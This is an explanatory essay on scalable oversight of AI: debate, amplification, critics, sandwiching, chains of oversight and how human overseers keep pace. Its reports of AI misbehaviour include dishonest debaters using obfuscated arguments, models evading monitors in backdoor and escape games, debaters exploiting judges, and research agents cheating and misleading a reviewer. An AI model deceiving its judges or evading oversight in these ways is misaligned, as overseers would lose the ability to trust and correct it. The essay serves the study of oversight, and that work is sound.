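Christiano thought that a low-bandwidth overseer could recognize a cat in a photograph, even though this seems to require seeing the whole photograph. He based this partly on a game, inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two players see an image and try to convince a judge, who can't see it, of different answers.

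One player might say the image shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily. An amplified system could work through the same claims in reverse, combining facts about pixels into facts about lines, then ears, and finally the animal.

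The game is a simple case of debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two AI players then took turns choosing the pixels. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both had to name their digit beforehand. The honest player won 88.9% of the time.

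Six positions in an image of 28 by 28 pixels carry about 48 bits, not counting the brightness of each pixel. That amount, which was enough for the judge, falls between Christiano's two figures. But the judge was a small image classifier, so the experiment can't show whether 48 bits are safe for a person to see.

The rules also made some lies more effective. The easiest way to mislead the judge was to claim that a digit was an 8 or a 9. OpenAI suggested that this was because players couldn't reveal black pixels, so an honest player couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a white line.

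People at OpenAI also played an informal version with photographs of cats and dogs, and the honest player usually won. The players could talk freely and only the number of revealed pixels was limited, so the judge wasn't restricted to a small amount of information. One person who played several rounds reported that players conveyed most of their information by drawing boxes on the image. He also found that a single pixel isn't enough to show some features. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but a light pixel could be a whisker or a reflection on dark fur.

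Another of his games depended on expertise. He correctly argued that an animal was a cat because dogs can't have tortoiseshell coats. A judge could check the fur's colour by looking at a pixel, but a judge who didn't know what the colour implied would have had to take his word for it, and he could have invented a similar fact just as confidently.

### Knowledge that the overseer can't use

Dai used translation to show what a low-bandwidth system would lose. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but can't explain everything she knows, so she can't split that knowledge into pieces for others to use. If no overseer may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano accepted this and wrote that, after enough splitting, the system might retain no knowledge of French and have only advice such as consulting a dictionary.

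Similarly, people can reliably tell apart two acquaintances who look alike without being able to describe the difference. In the pixel game, an honest player would need to put that difference into words before the judge could check it.

Christiano proposed accepting such losses. He described an "impoverished overseer" who could respond to only the billion most common questions, and asked whether enough copies of her could still become arbitrarily capable. The copies might not need to know French if they could learn to use a human translator safely. Using a translator would bring back some of the risk, since the translator's message could be an attack, but it would keep that risk separate from the AI's training.

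Saunders mainly warned against crediting amplification with the advantages of both kinds of overseer. High-bandwidth oversight resembles ordinary human work, and people could try some version of it immediately. Low-bandwidth oversight might stay secure as the system grows, but nobody has proposed a plan that has both advantages.

Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core that people understood, and a 50% chance it would use a messy one learned from humans. In a later exchange with Dai, Evan Hubinger wrote that low-bandwidth oversight would be nice if it worked, but seemed unlikely to be competitive. He preferred to filter strange inputs. This would let overseers keep their tacit knowledge, but the filter would have to detect attacks nobody had seen before.

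A commenter on Saunders's essay suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth system designs the core and a low-bandwidth system then does the work. The first system would handle fewer inputs, so it would have fewer chances to encounter an attack. Another reader asked what would happen if it encountered one anyway. A corrupted system could hide the attack in the core it produced, and the attack could then corrupt the people who inspected the core.

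### What the experiments have tested

Most published experiments on splitting up tasks used high-bandwidth overseers. For example, the labellers who compared summaries of novels read whole passages. These experiments still provide some evidence about the stricter method. If people can't do a task by splitting it into 15-minute pieces, they won't manage with pieces of a few words. Success with 15-minute pieces, however, would leave open whether those pieces can be split further.

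Christiano tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. In 2016 he wrote that the experience had made him significantly more optimistic about it, though he wasn't sure it was a practical way to automate programming. He later added a note saying that meta-execution couldn't work on its own, but that he still found the basic approach to security plausible. Interest in the idea seems to have faded, as someone who later searched LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found one passing reference in three years.

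A direct test would have to give the same work to overseers who see everything and overseers who see only a few words, and compare how hard each group is to corrupt. Christiano expected it to be difficult to tell whether meta-execution improved security, even if it could do the work.

Conversations with chatbots can shift people's political opinions, which is a reason to be cautious about Christiano's estimate of how often a search would find attacks on an overseer. He assumed that human testers would find them up to 1,000 times as often as chance, and an AI that was better than people at persuasion might find them much more often. This doesn't show that the attacks he feared exist, because changing someone's mind about politics is very different from persuading a trained overseer to sabotage her own project.

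A high-bandwidth overseer is exposed to whatever a persuasive AI writes. With a low-bandwidth overseer, the AI can choose only from the permitted list, so its skill at persuasion doesn't help if every item on the list is safe. This protection depends on the overseer starting each judgement afresh, because an attack can be spread over several messages. A developer can reset a model between judgements, but a person will remember what she has read. If she remembers four 27-bit inputs, she has taken in more than 100 bits, the amount that Christiano considered unsafe.

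## Giving the human judge help from other AI systems

An overseer who sees only a few words at a time is hard to corrupt, but she can't use much of what she knows. Other proposals let her read as much as she likes and give her AI assistants that look for what matters in the work she judges. This reduces the time and skill she needs, but she also has to decide which assistants to believe.

### Assistants that help with evaluation

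In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person first trains an agent by ordinary reward modelling on a task simple enough for her to judge alone. That agent then helps her judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps her judge a third, and so on. A helper might summarize long material, supply background facts or solve a small problem she hands over, but she still gives the feedback herself.

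One of their examples is an AI that learns to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the overseer too long, so AI assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the overseer can train the assistants by reward modelling too.

Leike and colleagues saw this as a form of iterated amplification in which the overseer splits up the evaluation of the work rather than the work itself. Ought later did much the same with its arguments about film reviews.

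The judge's hardest job is to think of everything that matters. If the assistants report on a novel's plot, grammar, characters and prose, but nobody checks its originality, the AI writing it can copy a published novel without penalty. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions. This helps only if the second agent finds something the first one missed.

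They also left open whether errors build up from one agent to the next. A toy model shows what the answer depends on. Let e be the share of the overseer's judgements that are wrong at one stage. Each new stage adds a share a of its own errors, and each error at the previous stage causes b errors at the next:

next e = a + b × e

Suppose each stage adds an error rate a of 1% and carries over b times the previous stage's error rate. If b is 0.5, the error rate never rises above 2%. If b is 1, it reaches 10% after ten stages, and if b is 1.5, it reaches almost 50% after eight. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep errors from growing by using several agents at once or by training agents to look for one another's mistakes.

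The overseer does a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage. Leike and colleagues expected her to leave more of the details to her assistants as she came to trust them, so the method also depends on her trust being well founded.

### Critics

A critic is an assistant trained to find faults in another AI's work. In 2022, William Saunders and his colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

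OpenAI later trained a critic for computer code. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reported that the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also described bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Sorting real faults from imaginary ones can be a lot of work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a critic objects to 80 of the faulty programs and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Only 31% of its objections are correct. An overseer who accepts them all will reject 180 sound programs, and one who can't follow them has to guess which are correct. The critic also gives no help with the 20 faulty programs it missed.

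A second AI could point out flaws in the criticism, and a third could point out flaws in the second AI's response. Irving and colleagues arrived at the idea of debate by following this sequence to its end.

### How a debate works

In a debate, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. A reward model can judge most of the training debates in the person's place. Once trained, the system can answer questions without a debate.

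In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known or remembered either fact. The debaters never list everything good or bad about the two places, because they follow a single line of argument until one of them can't answer.

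The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In that argument, they replaced the human judge with a fast program that always answers simple questions correctly.

On its own, this program can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. It can handle harder ones, such as a large Sudoku, if an AI gives it a proposed solution to check. If another AI can argue against that solution, the program can handle still harder questions, and each further reply lets it judge harder ones again. If longer questions get proportionately longer debates, the program can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time.

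Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and they continue. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check 20 additions and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

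### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater makes the best possible move. Bob wins because he can work out which half contains the error. A computer can easily count the primes below a million, but nobody knows how to count the primes below a 300-digit number, so Bob might be sure that Alice's total was wrong and still not know which half to challenge.

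*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version of debate that demands less of the honest debater, who needs only a manageable amount of computation even against a dishonest debater with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For example, an AI that wrote a large program would have to document how and why every part of it works.

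The theorem also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes about simple questions. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches what one already believes. They thought judges above some level of skill could support very strong debaters, but they didn't know whether people were that skilled. Their suggestions included taking a majority vote, giving better judges more weight and training judges.

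Judges also have to follow unfamiliar rules. A debater can win by refuting one of an opponent's points, so the judge must disregard the other points, however moving. She should reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle, but only if the debater can show that it is.

The judge must also hold the debaters to their original claims. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the liar could change the claimed digit during the debate.

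### Flaws that neither debater can find

OpenAI researchers tried debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. Some debaters gave ambiguous answers and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the argument after the ambiguous answer.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found no way to counter what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument contains a fatal error but is so long that neither debater knows where the error is.

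They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians knew wasn't prime, although nobody had found its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. (Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than showing that they exist.)

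The physics debates produced more convincing cases. A dishonest debater can choose claims that would be true if the wrong answer were right, but that otherwise each have about an even chance of being true. Out of ten such claims, around five are likely to be false, and a wrong answer is easy to defend from five false assumptions. The honest debater may not know which of the claims are false.

A flawed argument looks much like a sound one to the judge when an honest critic can't find the mistake. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, the critic can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the bad one. A dishonest critic can say the same about an argument with no mistakes. A judge who checks 100 random steps of the flawed argument has a 10% chance of finding the error.

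Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search for flaws, or so robust that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments, and that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. An expert can often be 90% sure of something without being able to write out the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

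### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat this on that claim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

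In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50% probability. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of these estimates was too low, which she can't reliably do without knowing something about where the factors are. Her argument no longer helps her, because it confuses her as well as Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with about as much computation as she uses.

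Honest provers are at a disadvantage when their arguments are delicate. Suppose Alice has a correct argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be true. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the whole argument appears to have only a 37% chance of being right. The proof's guarantee that an honest Alice will win therefore applies only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. An argument based on many overlapping tests of a program might qualify, since no single test has to be conclusive.

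The method rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but an AI trained this way might not get credit for some of its best work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought people should distrust arguments that rely on precise combinations of vague judgements anyway.

Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The proof still assumes that the debaters can consult human judgement and get a correct answer. The method helps when arguments are too hard for the debaters to search, but not when the judge consistently gets the simple questions wrong.

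### Testing help before anyone needs it

It is difficult to test whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do, because the researchers also need to know the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the AI without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end.

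Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version of this approach in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered specialist exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to look at. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without its help.

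The experiment was small, with five people on each task and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues left out the best person in each group because, without help, these two did better than the model (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, compared with 57% and 49% for the others). This was reasonable, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it left only four people per task.

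The experiments also used existing answer keys in place of experts and didn't retrain the model. The results therefore show that people can get useful information from an unreliable assistant by questioning it, but not that people with such help can train an AI as well as experts could.

### A missing text or a missing skill

The two tasks were difficult for different reasons. Anyone with half an hour could have read the story and answered the questions, but most people wouldn't have known the law or medicine in a professional exam even with extra time.

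Many debate experiments use stories too. Only the debaters can read the story, which is a convenient way to give them an advantage over the judge. In the first such experiments, by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of stories and found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after hearing from one person who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debates between AI systems showed no such advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues explained the contrast with the earlier experiments by noting that their judges couldn't see the story at all, could ask questions, and decided when to stop.

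Khan and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known results on debate. Human judges answering questions about a story they couldn't read were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate between language models. When the judges were weaker language models, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%.

These gains are large, but the judge's job is unusually simple when her only disadvantage is that she can't see the story. If one debater quotes a sentence that contradicts the other debater, she can understand it as well as they can. An overseer reading a flawed proof in an unfamiliar field may miss the error even though she can see the whole text. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges and debaters the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

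The newest test with people looks at judges who lack knowledge of the topic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with each copy defending one statement in three short turns. Each human judge chose a statement before and after reading one debate. Language models judged the same debates.

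| Judge | Right before the debate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People's accuracy rose 16 points, from below the 50% expected from guessing to just under 58%. A training signal that is wrong 42% of the time would be poor, but it beats the alternative in the same study, in which people questioned one AI that argued for an assigned answer. Their accuracy was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

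A developer could improve the signal by using only the judgements that people are sure of. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of judgements with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but only 28% of all judgements met that threshold. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't help.

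The experiment is also relevant to Irving and colleagues' worry about belief bias. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Human judges on the whole moved towards the truth, so a model imitating a biased judge may not respond to debate as a biased person would.

### When the gap widens

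Even if the judge is only slightly weaker than the AI at first, the gap may grow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used games between language models to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. One model, the Guard, tried to oversee another, the Houdini, which tried to get past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

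They also analysed chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain succeeds only if every step does. The table gives the chance of this when the final model is 400 points stronger than the first and each game uses its best number of steps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
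| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a concealed flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Taking smaller steps makes each step safer but adds more chances to fail. If a game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, covering a 400-point gap in one step succeeds half the time. With two 200-point steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four 100-point steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

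Debate did best because smarter judges were more accurate on the main set of questions, while smarter debaters were no better at fooling them. This is encouraging for chains of AI judges, but a human overseer doesn't get smarter when a new model comes out. She can directly check only the first step in the chain, and has to rely on each trusted model to check the next.

The differences between games are more informative than the exact percentages. All the players were language models, the simulated escapes were role-play, and on one set of debate questions the judges barely improved with capability. In the backdoor game, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because their flawed programs worked, rather than because they hid the flaws better. Still, the success rates fall as the gap grows, and even the highest is very low for safety work. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that US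 aircraft must have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 hours.

Later work by Elasky and colleagues (2026), as reported by Carro and colleagues, suggests that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they are only better at arguing, they have no extra knowledge of the right answer to pass on to her.

Researchers have also begun to train models with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label rewards, with a judge who sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. Carro and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

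### Dividing the work between people and AI

A developer can give a person only the judgements that she is likely to get right more often than the AI, instead of helping her with every one. Google DeepMind, which calls the general problem amplified oversight, studied this approach in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People and AI together checked facts in AI-written answers better than either did alone when the researchers used the AI's ratings where it was confident and people's ratings elsewhere.

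Consider an AI that is confident about 70% of claims and right about 95% of those, but right about only 60% of the rest. It is right 84.5% of the time overall. If people are right about 80% of the claims the AI is unsure of, having them judge those claims raises the total to 90.5%. But if a better AI gets 85% of those claims right, handing them to people lowers overall accuracy. The division of work may therefore need to change with each new model, and someone has to know how accurate both people and the AI are on the claims that are hardest to check. The AI's confidence also has to match its accuracy, because people won't review the claims it is confidently wrong about.

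The same researchers gave people an AI assistant to help them check claims. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed search results and evidence without a verdict.

This is automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and another in which a risk score didn't improve people's decisions because they anchored on the number. A speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* wanted debate to avoid this by ending with the person fully understanding why an answer is correct, which is a much higher standard than picking the right answer more often.

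### Helpers with the same blind spots

A helper is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI's work contains 100 errors. A helper flags 70 of them, and the overseer finds 30% of the rest herself, so together they find 79. Now suppose the helper is a copy of the same AI and misses half of those 70. It flags 35, she finds about 20 of the other 65, and together they find about 55. She may find even fewer if she trusts work the helper didn't flag.

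Carro and colleagues found signs of this in panels of AI judges. They had seven judges discuss each debate after reading it. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the discussion lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could have been chance. When the judges came from several models and had different personas, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

In the panels of identical judges, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often (16.5% of the time) than wrong ones (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they gave up wrong answers more often. Using models from different developers is therefore probably worthwhile, but models trained on much of the same text may still share many mistakes. If people also miss those mistakes, they could make the kind of wrong safety assessment that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns about.

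### AI systems that do the alignment research

AI helpers can also take over the search for better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that try to fix one bad behaviour at a time in a smaller language model. The paper covers ten such behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

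Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the smaller model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five public tests and was zero unless the method improved on every test. A method also failed if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

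The best methods improved behaviour on all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also worked on seven of these problems, each spending up to eight hours developing a method for one of them. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

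That comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it reflects luck as well as skill. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. A fairer conclusion is that trying many ideas is now cheap, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the people were paid $150. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own.

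In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This resembles one step in a chain of oversight, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one, but the score covers only the same ten problems.

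People still made the agents' success measurable by choosing the ten behaviours, selecting and checking the tests, and deciding which shortcuts to forbid. This approach suits problems that have a good test, but it doesn't cover research that people have to evaluate by reasoning, such as research on whether a new oversight method will work on much more capable systems.

The checking also relied heavily on AI. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code before each run and reviewed the transcripts that a monitor had flagged for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about what their method did. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agents might overlook the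 same things.

Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, so that people could follow what it had tried. Someone still has to read those papers, and reading all 1,601 at half an hour each would take about 800 hours. The agents also have no score to improve if a dangerous behaviour is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

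## Whether a human can keep pace and stay present during deployment

Even a correct judgement can come too late, because a deployed AI keeps acting while its overseer thinks, and other people and programs start to rely on what it has done.

Some mistakes, such as a misspelled name in a report, are as easy to correct next week as today. But if an agent puts a faulty formula into a program that other programs use, the damage spreads until somebody corrects the formula. If the damage doubles every hour and the overseer takes five hours to respond, it will be 2⁵ = 32 times larger by then.

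The table shows how many times larger a mistake becomes during different delays, where k is the factor by which it multiplies each hour.

| k | 1 hour | 5 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | about 17,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | about 17 million |

Few mistakes could grow 17 million times, because there is a limit to how much they can damage. In the earlier car example, k was 1, so an old error didn't grow by itself, though wind and friction kept adding new ones.

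### How much feedback a growing error needs

The data-rate theorem of control theory gives the minimum feedback needed to keep a growing error within limits. Applying it to human overseers is only an illustration and doesn't come from Shah's essay.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied an error X that changes at each step by the rule

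next X = k × X + Z − U

Here Z is a random disturbance and U is a correction. Whoever chooses the correction can't see X and receives only one of M possible messages at each step. Kostina and colleagues proved that M must be larger than k, and that the first whole number above k is enough. A choice among M messages carries log₂ M bits, so when k is above 1, the feedback must carry more than log₂ k bits per step.

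Suppose the error lies somewhere in a range of width L. A message that picks out one of M equal parts narrows the range to L/M, and growth in the next step then widens it by a factor of k, to k × L/M. The range can shrink over time only if M is larger than k.

If uncorrected error grows by a factor of k = 1.5 at each step, the overseer can keep it in check by answering yes or no at each step. With disturbances no larger than 1, the error then settles within 4 of zero. At k = 1.9 a yes or no still works, but the error settles only within 20 of zero. If the error doubles every hour and the overseer answers once an hour, the overseer needs at least three possible answers, such as "too high", "about right" and "too low".

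One person could easily give one yes-or-no answer an hour, but overseeing many agents is harder. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) quotes the standard condition, in which the requirements for separate growing errors add up. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once and each has its own mistake that doubles every hour. The overseers then have to supply more than 30,000 bits an hour. Someone who answers yes or no every second supplies at most 3,600 bits an hour, so the company needs at least nine people working without breaks. If each answer takes ten minutes, it needs more than 5,000 people.

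A yes-or-no answer carries less than one bit if it is predictable, and an overseer who approves everything supplies no information. If an overseer says yes 97% of the time, as users of Claude Code did, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits, and the number of people needed rises from nine to 43.

Kostina and colleagues also considered feedback with a fixed delay. The delay doesn't change the number of bits required, but it makes the error larger. If the error doubles every hour, the feedback has three possible answers, and disturbances are no larger than 1, prompt feedback keeps the error within 3. A five-hour delay raises that limit to 127, because the 3 grows to 96 and the disturbances that accumulate in the meantime can add another 31. Both systems count as stable, but only prompt feedback protects a machine that breaks when the error reaches 50.

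Another of their results covers the case where the overseer gives feedback on only some steps. With k = 1.5 and yes-or-no answers, she has to answer on more than 58% of steps, and every sufficiently long stretch of time has to contain enough of her answers.

These results are for linear systems, in which errors grow by a fixed factor and corrections subtract from them. *Action-Directed Information* notes that the same kind of formula may not give the threshold for a nonlinear system, and that a machine can behave predictably while following the wrong path after a fault. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) adds that keeping a nonlinear system near a point and keeping it inside a region are fundamentally different problems. An AI agent at work in a company is not linear, and its mistakes have no single known k. A company therefore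 can't use these calculations to decide how many overseers to hire, but they do explain why an overseer can give enough feedback in total and still give it too late.

### How often designers expected to need people

Christiano's counterfactual loop removes most of the delay, because the system acts on a prediction of its overseer's answer instead of waiting for the real one. In his essay on Arbital, he gave "keeping us sharp" as one reason for still asking the overseer sometimes, but considered it a very weak requirement. Because the real answers can take so long, he thought even a whole electorate could act as the overseer.

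Christiano expected the predictions to keep up with a changing world, provided the predictor has information about a change and can predict how people would respond to it. A new law would probably meet these conditions. But the predictor may have no evidence of a change in what people want, and then the system has to wait until it next consults someone. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions an hour and consults someone about 0.001% of them, its consultations are 100 hours apart on average. If 1,000 such machines share what they learn, they get a new answer every six minutes on average.

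He also acknowledged that any form of oversight depends on the system's cooperation. A flexible system with the goal of excluding people would have many opportunities to do so, however often it was supposed to consult them.

Hubinger saw even less need for people in iterated amplification. He noted that the procedure stays effectively the same if the model replaces the human a fixed fraction of the time, or mainly when it is confident. In his exchange with Wei Dai, he expected the human to drop out fairly quickly, because she is useful mostly until the model learns to split questions properly. After that, the model would consult copies of itself.

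This makes sense for teaching a skill, since a good way to split a question today will probably still be good next year. It makes less sense for learning what people want, because that can change, and copies of a model can't get information about the change from one another if none of them has it. Someone would have to supply it from outside.

People would still have to inspect the model whenever its training target changes, which Hubinger's survey calls intermittent oversight. The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start hiding the evidence. He suggested that inspectors might instead check for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as whether the model chooses its answers by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences.

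The timing of these inspections depends on training rather than elapsed time. If a developer stops training a model when it is released, the target stops changing and the inspections end, even though the model still encounters new situations.

### Asking before important decisions

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted to keep people involved even after AI outperforms them at essentially every job. In his December talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed that AI systems ask for human approval before taking any consequential action, such as making a sufficiently large transaction or firing someone. He called this a leash, though the AI itself would enforce it.

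A person's approval would count only if she understood the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so clicking "OK" wouldn't be enough. The AI might have to teach her the background and even quiz her. This is a much better safeguard against automatic approval than a permission button, but it takes time. If explaining each decision and testing her understanding takes an hour, one person can approve eight in a working day, and a company whose AI makes 400 such decisions a day needs 50 people to approve them.

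Unlike Christiano's proposal, Schulman's handles delay by having the AI wait before it takes a consequential action, so the action can't do harm in the meantime. The company loses time, and waiting is safe only if nothing urgent happens during the delay. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and a small change to a widely used program might not seem consequential until it fails.

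He described his idea as deeply flawed and expected a lot of pressure to abandon it because it would slow things down. He was even more worried that regulators would use such rules to keep AI out of jobs it could do well. He compared this to New York's subways, which he said still had conductors because their union had lobbied for them.

### The cost of waiting

The pressure comes from time lost waiting for a person to answer. If an AI needs a minute for each decision and asks a person about one in a hundred, and her answer takes four hours, a hundred decisions take 340 minutes instead of 100. A competitor whose AI never asks gets through 3.4 times as much work. The first AI can work on other tasks while it waits, but only if they don't depend on her answer.

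Schulman thought that companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people, and that the same could happen in armies and governments. Financial markets already work this way to some extent. Trading programs buy and sell without waiting for anyone, and in the Flash Crash of 2010 they drove prices down sharply within minutes, too fast for a trader who needed half an hour to understand what was happening.

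Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, compare how quickly harm can occur with how quickly a person can understand the problem and react. If harm comes first, watching the system live can't prevent it. Engineers set strict limits on a car's fuel injector beforehand, for example, rather than supervising each injection. This works because they can describe everything the injector might do, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI agent.

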